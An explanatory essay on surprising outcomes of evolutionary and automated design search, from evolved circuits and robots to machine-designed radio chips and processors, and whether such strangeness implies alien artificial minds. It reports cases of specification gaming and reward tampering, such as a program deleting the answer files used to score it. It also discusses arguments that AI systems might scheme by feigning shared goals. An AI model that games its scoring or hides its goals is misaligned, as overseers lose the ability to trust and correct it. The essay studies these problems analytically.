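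In another experiment, researchers scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One had deleted the files, and without them the scoring code gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers. In a third project, researchers limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

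Peter Krcah's toppling jumpers evolved after he had already corrected his scoring rule once. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally a tall tower scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored how far from the ground a creature's lowest block travelled, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Some scores rose almost tenfold. The new winners had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

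Other scores left out things that experts take for granted. An evolved lens system was twice as good as designs that earlier work had identified as probably the best, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got one in which all the atoms occupied the same point. They corrected their energy model, got another result that broke a different physical law, and ended the collaboration. A search for underground rock layouts that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions found some with very high scores that no geologist would have proposed, because they were wrong. An expert said that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could think of them as solutions.

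Evolved systems can also exploit patterns in how a test is run. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learned which objects were safe to eat. They randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation so that the networks could not inherit the answers. But they always alternated food and poison, and the best networks ignored what the objects looked like and ate every other item. This strategy stopped working when the researchers randomised the order.

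### Bugs that earned a high score

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. Candidates scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Feldt expected slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. After finding no fault in the evolutionary program, he checked the simulator. When the force grew too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Candidates that would have wrecked the aircraft therefore scored as if they had put no stress on it. This led Feldt to propose evolutionary search as a way of finding bugs.

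The same year, students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output units used an exponential function, so it could choose a square extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. Networks that opened with such a move won many games, so selection favoured them. The search used only the results of the games and no information about how the opponents worked.

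A similar bug affected the soft robots of Nick Cheney and his colleagues. To save computing time, their simulator advanced in larger time steps when a body had fewer cells. Very small bodies evolved, and the steps became so large that a robot's lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force, which made the robots vibrate across the floor.

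In the Atari game Q\*bert, a search by a team at the University of Freiburg found a sequence of moves that finished the first level without starting the next. Instead, the platforms blinked and the player collected points for as long as the game lasted. The best published score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug, and the collection does not explain its cause.

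### Solutions that did the job

Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage, so they used a simulator to build a repertoire of gaits from which a damaged robot could find one that still worked. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides designs into cells according to chosen features and looks for the best design in each cell. Here the features were the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty. But the algorithm did not require the robot to walk on its feet, and it filled the cell with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

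MAP-Elites produced another unexpected movement when researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected that the arm could only push a small box around the table. Instead, the search found ways to hit the box with the gripper that forced the fingers open and then closed around it.

Laura Grabowski and her colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense whether there was a nutrient beneath them and which way to turn, but not whether the trail had ended. The researchers therefore expected even the best organism to take one step too many and lose a little fitness. In one run, an organism evolved a step counter, stopped exactly at the end of the trail, and got a perfect score.

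As the collection describes it, the organism stopped after a fixed number of steps, which would work only if the trail always ended there. If so, it relied on a regularity in the test, just as Ellefsen's networks relied on alternating food and poison. The collection treats the networks as a failure and the step-counting organism as elegant. That difference comes from what the experimenters wanted and is little evidence of how inventive the search was.

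In Babak Hodjat's case, evolution produced a set of rules for a multiplexer, a device that selects which of several inputs to pass on. The solution had so few rules that his team suspected a bug, but it passed every possible test. It could leave out some conditions because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules.

Peter Bentley evolved furniture after professional designers told him that a computer could not invent even a table. He scored candidates on properties such as a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. The results included a table with a heavy base and an ordinary four-legged table. One of the designs was built and stayed in use for nearly twenty years. The designers had underestimated the method, but some of its products, like Koza's circuits, were familiar.

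### Robots that reach a lamp in loops

The collection's clearest explanation of why a search might find an unusual design is its account of robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to approach a light. Watson, Ficici and Pollack describe the experiment in full in *Embodied Evolution* (2002). Eight robots, each 12 centimetres across, drew power from an electrified floor as they moved around a pen of 130 by 200 centimetres with a lamp in the middle. When a robot reached the lamp, a built-in routine sent it to a random place at the edge of the pen to start again.

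The researchers mainly wanted to show that evolution could run without a central computer, so the robots bred with one another. Each robot's virtual energy rose when it reached the lamp and fell slightly each time it broadcast a gene. Robots with more energy broadcast more often. Each broadcast contained one randomly chosen gene, its value sometimes changed by 1. Another robot within a few centimetres might replace its own value with the one it received. Robots with less energy were more likely to do this, so the settings of successful robots spread.

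A genotype consisted of four whole numbers from −8 to 7, which set the speeds of the two motors:

left motor = a + b × s
right motor = c + d × s

The variable s was 1 if the left light sensor detected more light than the right, and 0 otherwise, so the robot could do only two things. The textbook solution, from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, is to turn towards the brighter side. These robots did this by curving left when s was 1 and right when it was 0, which produced a weaving path to the lamp. The researchers tuned the numbers for this behaviour by hand as a comparison.

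Many of the evolved populations instead produced robots that always turned in the same direction and only tightened or widened the curve, so they reached the lamp in loops. Others made small reversing movements to correct their heading, and robots sometimes backed all the way to the light. Over six runs of 140 minutes, the evolved robots reached the lamp more often than the hand-tuned ones. In a statistical test, the probability that evolution did better was 0.935, slightly below the 0.95 that researchers usually require.

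The looping path was longer, but the robots could drive it faster. They read their light sensors infrequently, so a fast swaggering robot travelled too far before correcting its course and sometimes missed the lamp. The researchers had to run the hand-tuned version below top speed.

Lehman and colleagues say analysis revealed another reason, which is that an extremely large part of the genetic space leads to spinning, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part. In 2002 this was one of several untested hypotheses. Others were that spinning copes better with differences between robots and with collisions. Watson, a co-author of the collection, may have studied the question further, but the collection gives no figures.

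The design space has only 16⁴, or 65,536, genotypes, so they can all be counted. A robot turns away from the side with the faster motor. If the motors run at the speeds the formulas give, 6,580 genotypes (10 per cent) turn the robot towards the brighter side for both values of s, and 45,800 (70 per cent) turn it in the same direction for both. Many genotypes in each group would never reach the lamp, because the robot would spin on the spot or drift away. The count therefore doesn't settle how many working solutions of each kind there are, but it is consistent with the collection's explanation.

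If that explanation is right, the search found the unusual design because designs of that kind take up more of the search space, so random changes to a population's numbers are more likely to reach them. A person would start from the textbook solution instead. Changing the coding could change which kind of solution is more common. The retelling also makes the textbook solution sound more refined than the version the researchers tested, because it describes wheels driven in proportion to the light, while these robots could sense only which side was brighter.

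### Resemblances to living things

The last group of stories counts against the idea that evolved designs are alien, since the results were surprising because they resembled biology. Cheney's soft robots evolved opposing muscle groups that moved them like inchworms, and bone-like supports for a gait like a horse's gallop.

In Avida, the platform on which Lenski's team evolved logic functions, some populations ended up with genotypes about twice as long as their ancestor's 50 instructions. The ancestor's copying loop checks whether it has reached the end of the genotype after copying each instruction. A mutation that adds a second copy instruction to the loop makes it check only after every two. If the genotype has 51 instructions, the checks come after the 50th and the 52nd, so the loop misses the end and copies everything again. It reaches the end a second time after 102 instructions, and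 this time the check detects it. Many living things have also duplicated their whole genomes, but duplication in Avida depends on a detail of how its programs copy themselves.

Antoine Frénoy and his colleagues studied digital organisms that secrete a substance that helps their neighbours. When the researchers increased the fitness penalty for making it, most populations lost the genes for it, but some consistently kept them. In those populations the genes often overlapped with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion usually damaged metabolism too. Frénoy, then a master's student, didn't know that natural genomes also have overlapping genes, and he took the overlap for an uninteresting quirk of the software until colleagues told him.

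Evolved computer programs also tend to fill up with code that does nothing. Mutations in this code are harmless, so longer programs are more likely to have undamaged offspring. Thompson suggested a similar reason for the small working core of his tone detector. In both cases selection favoured designs that survive copying, although nobody had set that as a goal.

### What a solicited collection can show

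Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". Their method cannot establish this, because they asked for surprising results and published the best ones, and nobody knows how many experiments without surprises the contributors had run. They suggest surveying researchers on how often they are surprised, which would give a better estimate but would still rely on self-reports. The stories are better evidence that certain kinds of failure occur, since one well-described case is enough to show that.

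"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" describes its anecdotes as fact-checked, but its accounts of Thompson's circuit and Lenski's Avida experiment do not fully match the original papers. Lenski is a co-author, though Thompson is not, so even a first-hand account can differ from the original paper. The passage on Watson's robots also presents a hypothesis as a finding.

Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias, which is a reason to believe experimenters who say a result surprised them, but not to think that nobody else could have foreseen the design. They also say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, though it still sometimes surprises them. This suggests that part of the surprise comes from inexperience.

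Almost all of the stories end with an explanation of a sentence or two. The main exceptions are Thompson's circuit and the faults in Q\*bert, where the players' moves are clear but the cause inside the game is not. The collection therefore adds little to Thompson's circuit as evidence about designs that people cannot understand.

### Lists and warnings after 2018

In April 2018, Improbable Research's *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* presented the collection as comedy. AI safety researchers used it more seriously. Lehman and colleagues connect the misspecified scores in their stories to reward hacking, and say the stories show how hard it is to anticipate what an incentive will encourage. They advise researchers to look for loopholes as an adversary would, and to watch simulated solutions regularly instead of trusting the scores. They discuss AI safety in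 terms of goals and incentives, and don't claim that artificial minds will be alien.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of such cases in the same month. It combined examples from the collection with others gathered by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan. She included only behaviour that satisfied the stated objective but not the designer's intent, which she calls specification gaming. The list began with 30 examples, and readers later contributed 20 more through a public form. A comment on a second posting of the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, described an agent whose simulated world was controlled by a learned model. The agent moved in ways that stopped the monsters from firing at it and made fireballs vanish as they formed.

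Krakovna's list leaves out results that were merely surprising. This suits its focus on badly specified goals, but it excludes much of the evidence about unusual design, such as the elbow-walking robot and the looping robots. Readers who learn about artificial evolution from the list will mostly see it as a source of cheating. Like the 2018 collection, the list is also not a representative sample, since people submit the failures they notice and find worth telling.

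Krakovna uses the list to answer people who see one loophole and say that the designer should just close it. She argues that any one loophole may look obvious afterwards but fifty do not, and that closing them one by one will not work as a general solution. The collection gives this some support, since Krcah's correction opened a new loophole and the carbon physicists gave up after their second attempt. But the GenProg researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the scores and forbidding certain behaviour. Correction worked on small tasks, where somebody could see that the results were wrong. These cases do not show whether it would work for a system whose results people cannot easily check.

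She also separates badly designed reward functions from badly implemented ones. With a badly designed function, a system games the rule its designers wrote, as when a GenProg program returned an empty list. With a badly implemented one, the rule may be sensible, but a software fault lets the system obtain the reward anyway, as in Q\*bert. She calls this second kind reward tampering. Her distinction roughly matches the collection's division between misspecified scores and bugs. She noted that nobody then had a real example of a system taking control of the channel that delivers its reward. The program that deleted GenProg's answer files comes close, but the deletion resulted from an accidental change, and every competing program benefited equally.

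In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) brought the idea to a wider audience. They compare it to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat, and to a student who copies homework to get a good mark. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, introduces specification gaming to policymakers.

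A better score would not prevent every undesired goal. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not want. Ellefsen's foraging networks show part of the problem, because their score rewarded the right behaviour and the fault lay in the order in which the food was presented. But in a random order, the networks would have chosen badly, whereas a system with a misgeneralised goal would competently pursue the wrong goal.

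## Designs found by machine search since 2016, and whether people can understand them

When the 2018 collection appeared, Thompson's tone detector was still the main example of a design that people could not fully explain. Since 2016, researchers have used automated search to design radio chips, physics experiments, programs and whole processors. The designers of some of the radio chips say they cannot explain why their layouts work, but physicists have drawn new ideas from experiments that a computer proposed.

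### Radio parts made of tiles

Besides transistors, a radio-frequency chip (RFIC) contains metal structures called passives, which filter, split or combine signals. Engineers traditionally build them from textbook templates, such as coils, capacitors and lengths of track, each with one function, as Zhou and Sengupta (2026) explain in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* Inverse design starts from the required behaviour instead. Software divides an area into a grid of tiles, each either metal or empty, and a search, often a genetic algorithm, changes tiles until the structure meets the specification.

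*Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas* (Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, 2024) applies the method to antennas with two connections. The grid of 12 by 12 tiles allows 2¹⁴⁴ layouts, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Calculating the electromagnetic field around every candidate would take too long, so the researchers trained a neural network on 300,000 quick simulations and 128,000 accurate ones to predict the simulator's results. For any layout, the network predicts how much signal bounces back at each connection and how much leaks between them, at 81 frequencies from 20 to 40 GHz. A genetic algorithm then breeds layouts and uses the network to score them. Scoring a population of about 4,000 takes less than a second, and 100 generations take about two minutes.

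In this method, a genetic algorithm proposes the layouts, as one did for Thompson's circuits, and the neural network only predicts how each layout will behave. Press reports nonetheless often say that AI invented the designs. The search could exploit the network's mistakes, as Karl Sims's creatures exploited his simulator's, so engineers still have to check the best layouts in a full simulation and then in fabricated hardware.

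Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026), in *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner*, used machine search to design part of a Doherty amplifier, which combines two smaller amplifiers so that it wastes less power when the signal is weak. From measurements of the transistors, they calculated how the part joining the two amplifiers needed to behave electrically. They then searched for a layout with that behaviour on a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, which allows 2²²⁵ possibilities. Their 77,000 training simulations took about 129 hours.

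The researchers built two amplifiers, each of which delivered more than 25 watts. The amplifiers converted over 74 per cent of the supplied power into signal at best, and over 52 per cent at about an eighth of full power. The researchers knew what the joining part had to do and why, and the search supplied only its metal pattern.

At the University of Southern California, Vinay Chenna and his supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, search for chip designs using artificial evolution with a single parent and a single offspring, without a neural network. Their algorithm starts with a recognisable shape, such as a spiral, and adds or removes metal at random. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change only if performance has improved. Gruet (2026) describes the method in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, written for the university's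 website.

The grid extends through as many as seven layers of metal, and one component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts. Chenna calculates that producing enough training data for a neural network would take decades. A search that rejects every change for the worse can stop at a local peak, so the algorithm may not reach the best possible design, although Gruet writes that it runs until it does. A commercial manufacturer made working chips by its standard process, and the power amplifiers among them were more than 30 per cent efficient at the very high frequencies that car radar uses.

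### "Humans cannot really understand them"

The best-known study of machine-designed chips was published in Nature Communications by researchers at Princeton and IIT Madras, led by Kaushik Sengupta. Live Science quoted him as saying that the structures "look randomly shaped" and "Humans cannot really understand them." ZME Science wrote that no one really knows why the chips work so well. Wilkins wrote in Futurism that the researchers were "not entirely sure how" the chips work, and misidentified the journal as Nature.

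Sengupta's remark is most plausible if it means that nobody can tell what an irregular patch of metal does to a signal by looking at it. The claim that nobody knows how the chips work is much stronger. Zhou and Sengupta more cautiously write that how these structures work "has received little study". They mention recent measurements of the field close to one such filter that found currents in patterns resembling coupled lines and stubs, both standard elements of radio design. So at least some of the layouts may contain familiar parts that are hard to see.

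Chenna and Hashemi go further than Sengupta in that paper. Chenna says they have no explanation "at this point" for why the shapes work. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, says he constantly asks himself why the computer's design is better than his own and cannot answer. Gruet does not describe any failed attempt to analyze the layouts in detail, so it is hard to know whether such an analysis could explain them.

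The physics of these layouts is well known, since the search scores candidates in a simulator that contains only the standard theory of electromagnetism. An engineer can calculate the current in every tile of a layout but may lack a short account of which tiles matter and why. Thompson and Layzell had a different problem in 1999, because they suspected a physical effect in the silicon that they could not identify.

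Hashemi asked why the layout beats a conventional one. The general answer may be that a grid of tiles can also describe conventional shapes, at least roughly, so the best layout on the grid should be at least as good as the best conventional one that fits there. This explains why better layouts can exist, but not what makes any particular one good.

Accounts also differ on how much better the chips are. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Sengupta, says the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You reports that the layouts matched experienced engineers' designs and outperformed them in some cases. Both accounts compare the chips with human designs, which was never done for Thompson's circuit.

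Without an explanation of how a design works, engineers have no established way to find and fix the problem if the search fails to meet a specification or the finished chip behaves differently from the simulation.

### Translating a layout into a circuit

Zhou and Sengupta tested whether a language model could provide the missing explanations. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each layout as a grid of characters, along with facts about the materials and the simulated behaviour of a few simple shapes. The model could not run code or a simulator. It had to trace the signal's paths, propose an equivalent circuit (a diagram of ordinary components that should behave like the structure), and predict the structure's behaviour.

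Eight of the 22 layouts came from a genetic algorithm, five were random, one was a straight line, and eight were loops drawn by hand. The model correctly identified which pieces of metal were connected in all 22. It described one of the evolved layouts as a low-pass ladder, a type of circuit that George Campbell patented in 1917, followed by an inductor connected to ground. It also identified metal that touched nothing and labeled it as having no effect.

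Its numbers were less accurate. Zhou and Sengupta measured the error through the reflection coefficient Γ, which describes how much of a signal bounces back from a structure and with what delay. For a structure of impedance Z (its resistance to alternating current, written as a complex number), the usual formula is

Γ = (Z − 50) / (Z + 50)

where 50 ohms is the standard reference. The error is the distance between the predicted and simulated values of Γ. For the layout with the ladder, the model predicted an impedance of 6.3 + 9.3j ohms at 40 GHz, and the simulator gave 2.2 + 6.2j. Putting both into the formula gives an error of about 0.17, whereas a guess of 50 ohms would be wrong by about 0.92.

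The model's average error was 0.30 over all eight evolved layouts and all frequencies, compared with 0.76 for always guessing 50 ohms. Its error on the random layouts was 0.15. The model placed features of the evolved designs about 16 per cent too low in frequency. It estimated the intended frequency to within 15 per cent for all three 80 GHz designs but for none of the five 40 GHz designs. Correcting for the shift reduced the error on the evolved layouts from 0.28 to 0.08 over a slightly narrower frequency range. Zhou and Sengupta caution that they fitted and tested the correction on the same few designs.

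Most of the error came from the proposed circuits rather than the model's arithmetic, so the explanations were approximate. They also depended on the table of simple shapes. When the researchers removed it, the average error rose from 0.30 to 0.47.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the explanations were useful. They chose seven evolved designs that missed their specifications and let the model change at most 12 of the 324 tiles in each, with up to five simulations to check its edits. The model improved all seven and brought five within specification. The simulations allowed some trial and error, so an improvement is only moderate evidence that the model's diagnosis was right, but reaching a specification in so few attempts is better evidence.

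Zhou and Sengupta took the idea from research on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on large sets of numbers called weights. Earlier work suggested that a language model can read a network's weights, and can write weights for a required behaviour by first working out a program and then converting it. They compare the grid of tiles to the weights and the equivalent circuit to the program. The circuit and the program are both intermediate descriptions, between the raw details and the behaviour.

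The comparison works only if such a description exists. Electrical theory gives engineers good reason to expect that some equivalent circuit will fit a passive structure over a range of frequencies, though it may need many components. There is no similar reason to expect that every trained network can be reduced to a short program.

### Strange shapes with familiar jobs

Some recent designs look odd but do jobs that engineers understand well. Live Science's *Beyond human intuition* reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light used inverse design to make three parts for chips that carry light instead of electric current. One separates wavelengths, another sorts patterns of light, and the third is a mirror. The parts are up to 500 times smaller than earlier versions. The mirrors are about 11 micrometres long and reflect up to 98.5 per cent of the light.

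Toby Bi, the study's first author, says that the method often finds a structure "no human would have drawn". Engineers could imagine a smaller mirror, and they told the algorithm what it should do and how sharply its edges could curve, but they had no way to get from that description to a shape. The designers of NASA's bent-wire antenna had the same problem. The headline, which describes components smaller than engineers "could ever imagine", overstates Bi's point.

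AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system, decides where to place components on ordinary computer chips. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores over many attempts, rather than artificial evolution. According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who helped develop AlphaChip, say it once arranged components in a ring, which surprised engineers before the layout proved to work better.

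The ring is an unanticipated design, but it is easy to describe, and engineers who have seen one can try it. Goldie and Mirhoseini have a commercial interest in the story, because their company, Ricursive Intelligence, promotes the idea that AI will find unconventional layouts. The company optimises a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks and improving each separately, as is usual. This removes one of the restrictions that Thompson said kept engineers within a small part of the design space.

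### Experiments that taught physicists something

Melvin, a program by the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues, designs experiments in quantum optics, in which physicists pass light through arrangements of optical components. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015) introduced it, and *Active learning machine learns to create new quantum experiments* (2017) adds details of how it learns. The search has five steps:

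1. The program takes components from a toolbox and arranges them at random on a simulated table.
2. It calculates the quantum state of the light that the arrangement would produce.
3. It checks the state against criteria that the physicists have set, such as a particular kind of entanglement, a correlation between particles that has no everyday counterpart.
4. If the state passes, the program simplifies the arrangement by rules that people wrote.
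5. It adds useful groups of components to the toolbox, where they become single pieces for harder problems.

Unlike artificial evolution, which copies and alters the best arrangements, Melvin assembles new ones. Like code reuse in Avida, the fifth step lets the search reach a complicated result by building on solutions to easier problems.

The 2015 paper calls the techniques in Melvin's experiments "highly unfamiliar, but perfectly conceivable". *Quantum Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey, calls them correct and useful but asymmetric and "hard to understand intuitively". Both descriptions can be true, since a physicist may find a design baffling at first and work it out later.

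Physicists came to understand many of these designs. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020), by Melvin's developers, says that the results of such searches are "often interpretable for human scientists". Each decision in the search concerns a whole component that physicists already know. According to *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022), the approach had led to a dozen new experiments in several laboratories. Researchers also drew general ideas from the designs. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Quantum Technologies* (2022) gives the example of an entirely new way to make several photons interact, which physicists recognised in one of the program's surprising solutions and then generalised.

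Julian Miller and Peter Thomson hoped for this in the 1990s when they evolved arithmetic circuits to learn new design tricks. It is also a better case of machine originality than most of the surprises in the 2018 collection, because specialists treated the idea as new to their field and built on it. Both reviews describe results as "often" interpretable and attribute new concepts to "some" of them, so there may be solutions that nobody has explained.

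A later program by the same group, Theseus, represents an experiment as a graph, a network of points joined by coloured lines with adjustable strengths. Any quantum-optical experiment that a laboratory can build corresponds to such a graph, so the program can gradually adjust the strengths to improve the result, which is faster than trying random arrangements. According to the second of those 2022 reviews, people have also learned new concepts from its results.

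*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) applies computer search to the design of detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. Existing detectors are kilometres long, so nobody can build one for each candidate, and the search has to rely on a simulator. Whether a proposed design works remains a prediction until somebody builds it or at least tests its principle. Melvin's experiments were much easier to check because they fit on a laboratory table.

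### Code that people can read

Other searches produce programs. AlphaEvolve, a framework from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and automatic tests to score each version. The language models replace random mutation, so most of the changes they propose resemble what a programmer might write.

Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* describes ArchAgent, which Borivoje Nikolić and Sagar Karandikar at the University of California, Berkeley, built on AlphaEvolve. Its task was to find a better rule for deciding which data to discard when a processor's cache, its small, fast memory, is full. In two days, ArchAgent found a rule that let the processor complete 5.3 per cent more instructions per cycle than the best previous rule did on records of Google's workloads.

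On SPEC06, an older set of tests that researchers had already worked on heavily, the system took 18 days to gain another 0.9 per cent. The gain was smaller where people had tried hardest, so the size of an improvement may partly reflect their earlier effort. Karandikar calls the results a "first sign of life" that language models can create new logic and not just adjust existing settings. He also says the work still needed a lot of human guidance, with people supplying ideas and the model working out the details of the rules.

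Engineers can read the resulting rule and see what it does, which is harder with a pattern of metal tiles. But the code may not show why the rule suits the tests better than the alternatives. To find out, they could remove parts and measure the effect, as Lenski's team did with evolved programs in Avida. Good performance could also depend on a pattern peculiar to the test workloads, which would not be obvious from the code.

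Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports a more ambitious project. Architect Labs, a Palo Alto company, says its AI systems designed and verified Frostbite, a general-purpose processor with its own instruction set. The company says the agents started with "zero architectural priors", but they read papers and benchmarks before choosing a concept, and their language models had presumably learned about processors in training.

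Frostbite runs programs as interaction nets, a concept that dates from 1990. These are graphs of connected nodes that the machine rewrites in pairs. No two pairs overlap, so the chip can rewrite many of them at once and still get the same answer. Building a general-purpose processor around this idea is well outside ordinary practice, but a computer scientist could look up the theory and follow how it works.

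Nobody has yet manufactured the chip, but in simulation a cluster of four Frostbite tiles did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional core that the company would not name. The ratio was 6.02 on the 10 workloads the designers used for tuning and 3.83 on 15 they had held back, which suggests that tuning partly overfitted the design to the first group.

Architect Labs handled the problem of trust differently from the designers of the radio chips. Once the agents had chosen an architecture, they wrote its specification in a formal language that translates into Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Such a proof can establish that a design meets its specification even if no engineer understands the whole design. This partly answers Inman Harvey's 1997 question of who would guarantee a part that nobody understands. The proof cannot reveal a mistake in the specification itself.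 The agents' first plan for Frostbite, a 141-page document, contained many physically impossible figures, and the company deleted it.

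## Would strange circuits show that artificial minds will be strange?

Writers who moved from evolved circuits to artificial minds usually left part of their reasoning unstated. Written out, it has four steps:

1. A search that judges designs only by their scores can reach designs outside engineering practice.
2. What it finds there often differs from what engineers make.
3. People can produce minds by a search of this kind.
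4. Those minds may therefore differ greatly from ours, in how they work or in what they pursue.

One well-documented case is enough to prove that search sometimes produces strange designs, and Thompson's tone detector proves it for circuits. If minds are no exception, an artificial mind could also turn out very unlike ours. Showing that search typically produces strange designs requires counting the ordinary results too. To predict that artificial minds *will* be strange, we would need to know how often strange designs come from the searches that produce minds.

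### Why nobody knows how often it happens

Nobody knows how often search produces strange designs, even for circuits. The 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues drew on 90 submitted surprises from an unknown number of experiments. The rate would be 9 per cent if the field had run 1,000 experiments, but below 0.1 per cent if it had run 100,000. Ordinary results were common where researchers counted every run. Ten of Layzell's 20 runs produced the oscillator he wanted, and Koza's searches sometimes arrived at designs that had been patented long before.

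Lehman and colleagues reply with an argument that does not depend on their sample. Natural evolution keeps surprising biologists, and a program that copies, varies and selects follows the same principles, so Lehman and colleagues think people should by default expect similar creativity from the program. They suggest that surprise may be "a universal property of all complex evolving systems". They offer no formal proof, and their argument covers only surprise.

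Some writers estimate how often strange outcomes occur by counting possibilities instead of results. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the pattern of reasoning that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get Xs unless we have a strong reason to expect Ys. Conventional circuits fill a tiny part of the design space, so by this reasoning a search will probably end up somewhere else. Writers on AI risk reason the same way about goals, since those compatible with human survival may be a tiny fraction of all possible goals.

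Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack one such argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' interests while it pursues other goals. The argument is that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, because schemers could have a wide variety of goals, whereas a system that isn't scheming must have benign ones. SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this style of reasoning to the creationist argument that life cannot have evolved because almost no possible proteins work.

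Thompson's experiment shows that counting possible designs is not enough to predict what a search will find. Presumably only a minute fraction of his 2¹⁸⁰⁰ strings would build a tone detector, so judging by the count alone, he should never have found one. He found one because each generation built on the last and the score rewarded partial success. Where a search ends depends on its starting point, its steps and its score, as well as on how many designs of each kind exist. The number of designs can still matter when nothing else favours one kind of solution. Watson's robots may have reached their lamp in loops because far more settings produce looping. Joe Carlsmith, the AI safety researcher whose report Belrose and Pope were answering, welcomed their criticism and thought that more work might clarify the theoretical arguments or debunk them.

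### The experimenter's choice

Some of the strangeness came from decisions the experimenters made beforehand. Anyone who evolves a circuit has to decide whether the search may try every possible design or only those that resemble conventional circuits. In their 1999 analysis of the tone detector, Thompson and Layzell saw advantages in a restricted search, because the space is smaller, engineers can understand every design in it, and they know that some of those designs can do the job.

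Thompson and Layzell nevertheless preferred to give evolution more freedom. The larger space might contain better circuits, and also circuits that are easier to improve by small changes than conventional architectures, which come from top-down design. They also hoped to learn from the results, and wrote that for this evolution needs "the freedom to produce circuits that work in an unexpected way".

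A sceptic can reply that the tone detector shows what happens when a researcher deliberately allows strange designs. Koza's searches used ordinary parts, and engineers could understand the resulting circuits. On this view, the developers of an artificial mind could also choose restrictions, so a strange result would be partly their own doing.

But Thompson and Layzell's reasons would appeal to any developer who cares mostly about performance. Present AI systems are a mixed case, because developers still design the skeleton of a neural network but do not specify how it should use its billions of weights. They train most systems by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's errors, then moves every weight slightly to reduce them. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds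 It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, notes that this method only adjusts numbers within a fixed skeleton of operations. Natural selection can try entirely different ways of building an organism.

### Different from engineers, or different from people

The argument also changes its standard of comparison. Evolved circuits differ from what engineers make, but the conclusion compares artificial minds with human ones. Natural selection produced the human brain, so an artificial mind that breaks the rules of engineering might be more like ours for that reason.

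Thompson and Layzell thought that the right tools for analysing an evolved circuit are sometimes closer to neuroscience than to electronic engineering, because the circuit may not divide into parts with separate roles. They replaced the general aim of "understanding" with precise questions, such as whether the circuit would behave consistently over a long time. Their advice is a reason to expect artificial minds to be as inscrutable as ours, as Taubes did, but not a reason to expect them to be alien.

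However, two searches that use the same method can produce very different results. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if evolution ran twice from about the level of jellyfish, the outcomes would almost certainly differ. Most of the animals that evolution has produced also lack the values people care about. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs so that they can have more of their own.

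Digital evolution offers evidence on both sides. Sims's separate runs could produce completely different ways of moving, but Lehman and colleagues devote a whole category to results that resemble those of living nature "despite vast divergence in medium and conditions". Many of these similarities have an identifiable common cause, such as the physics of moving a soft body.

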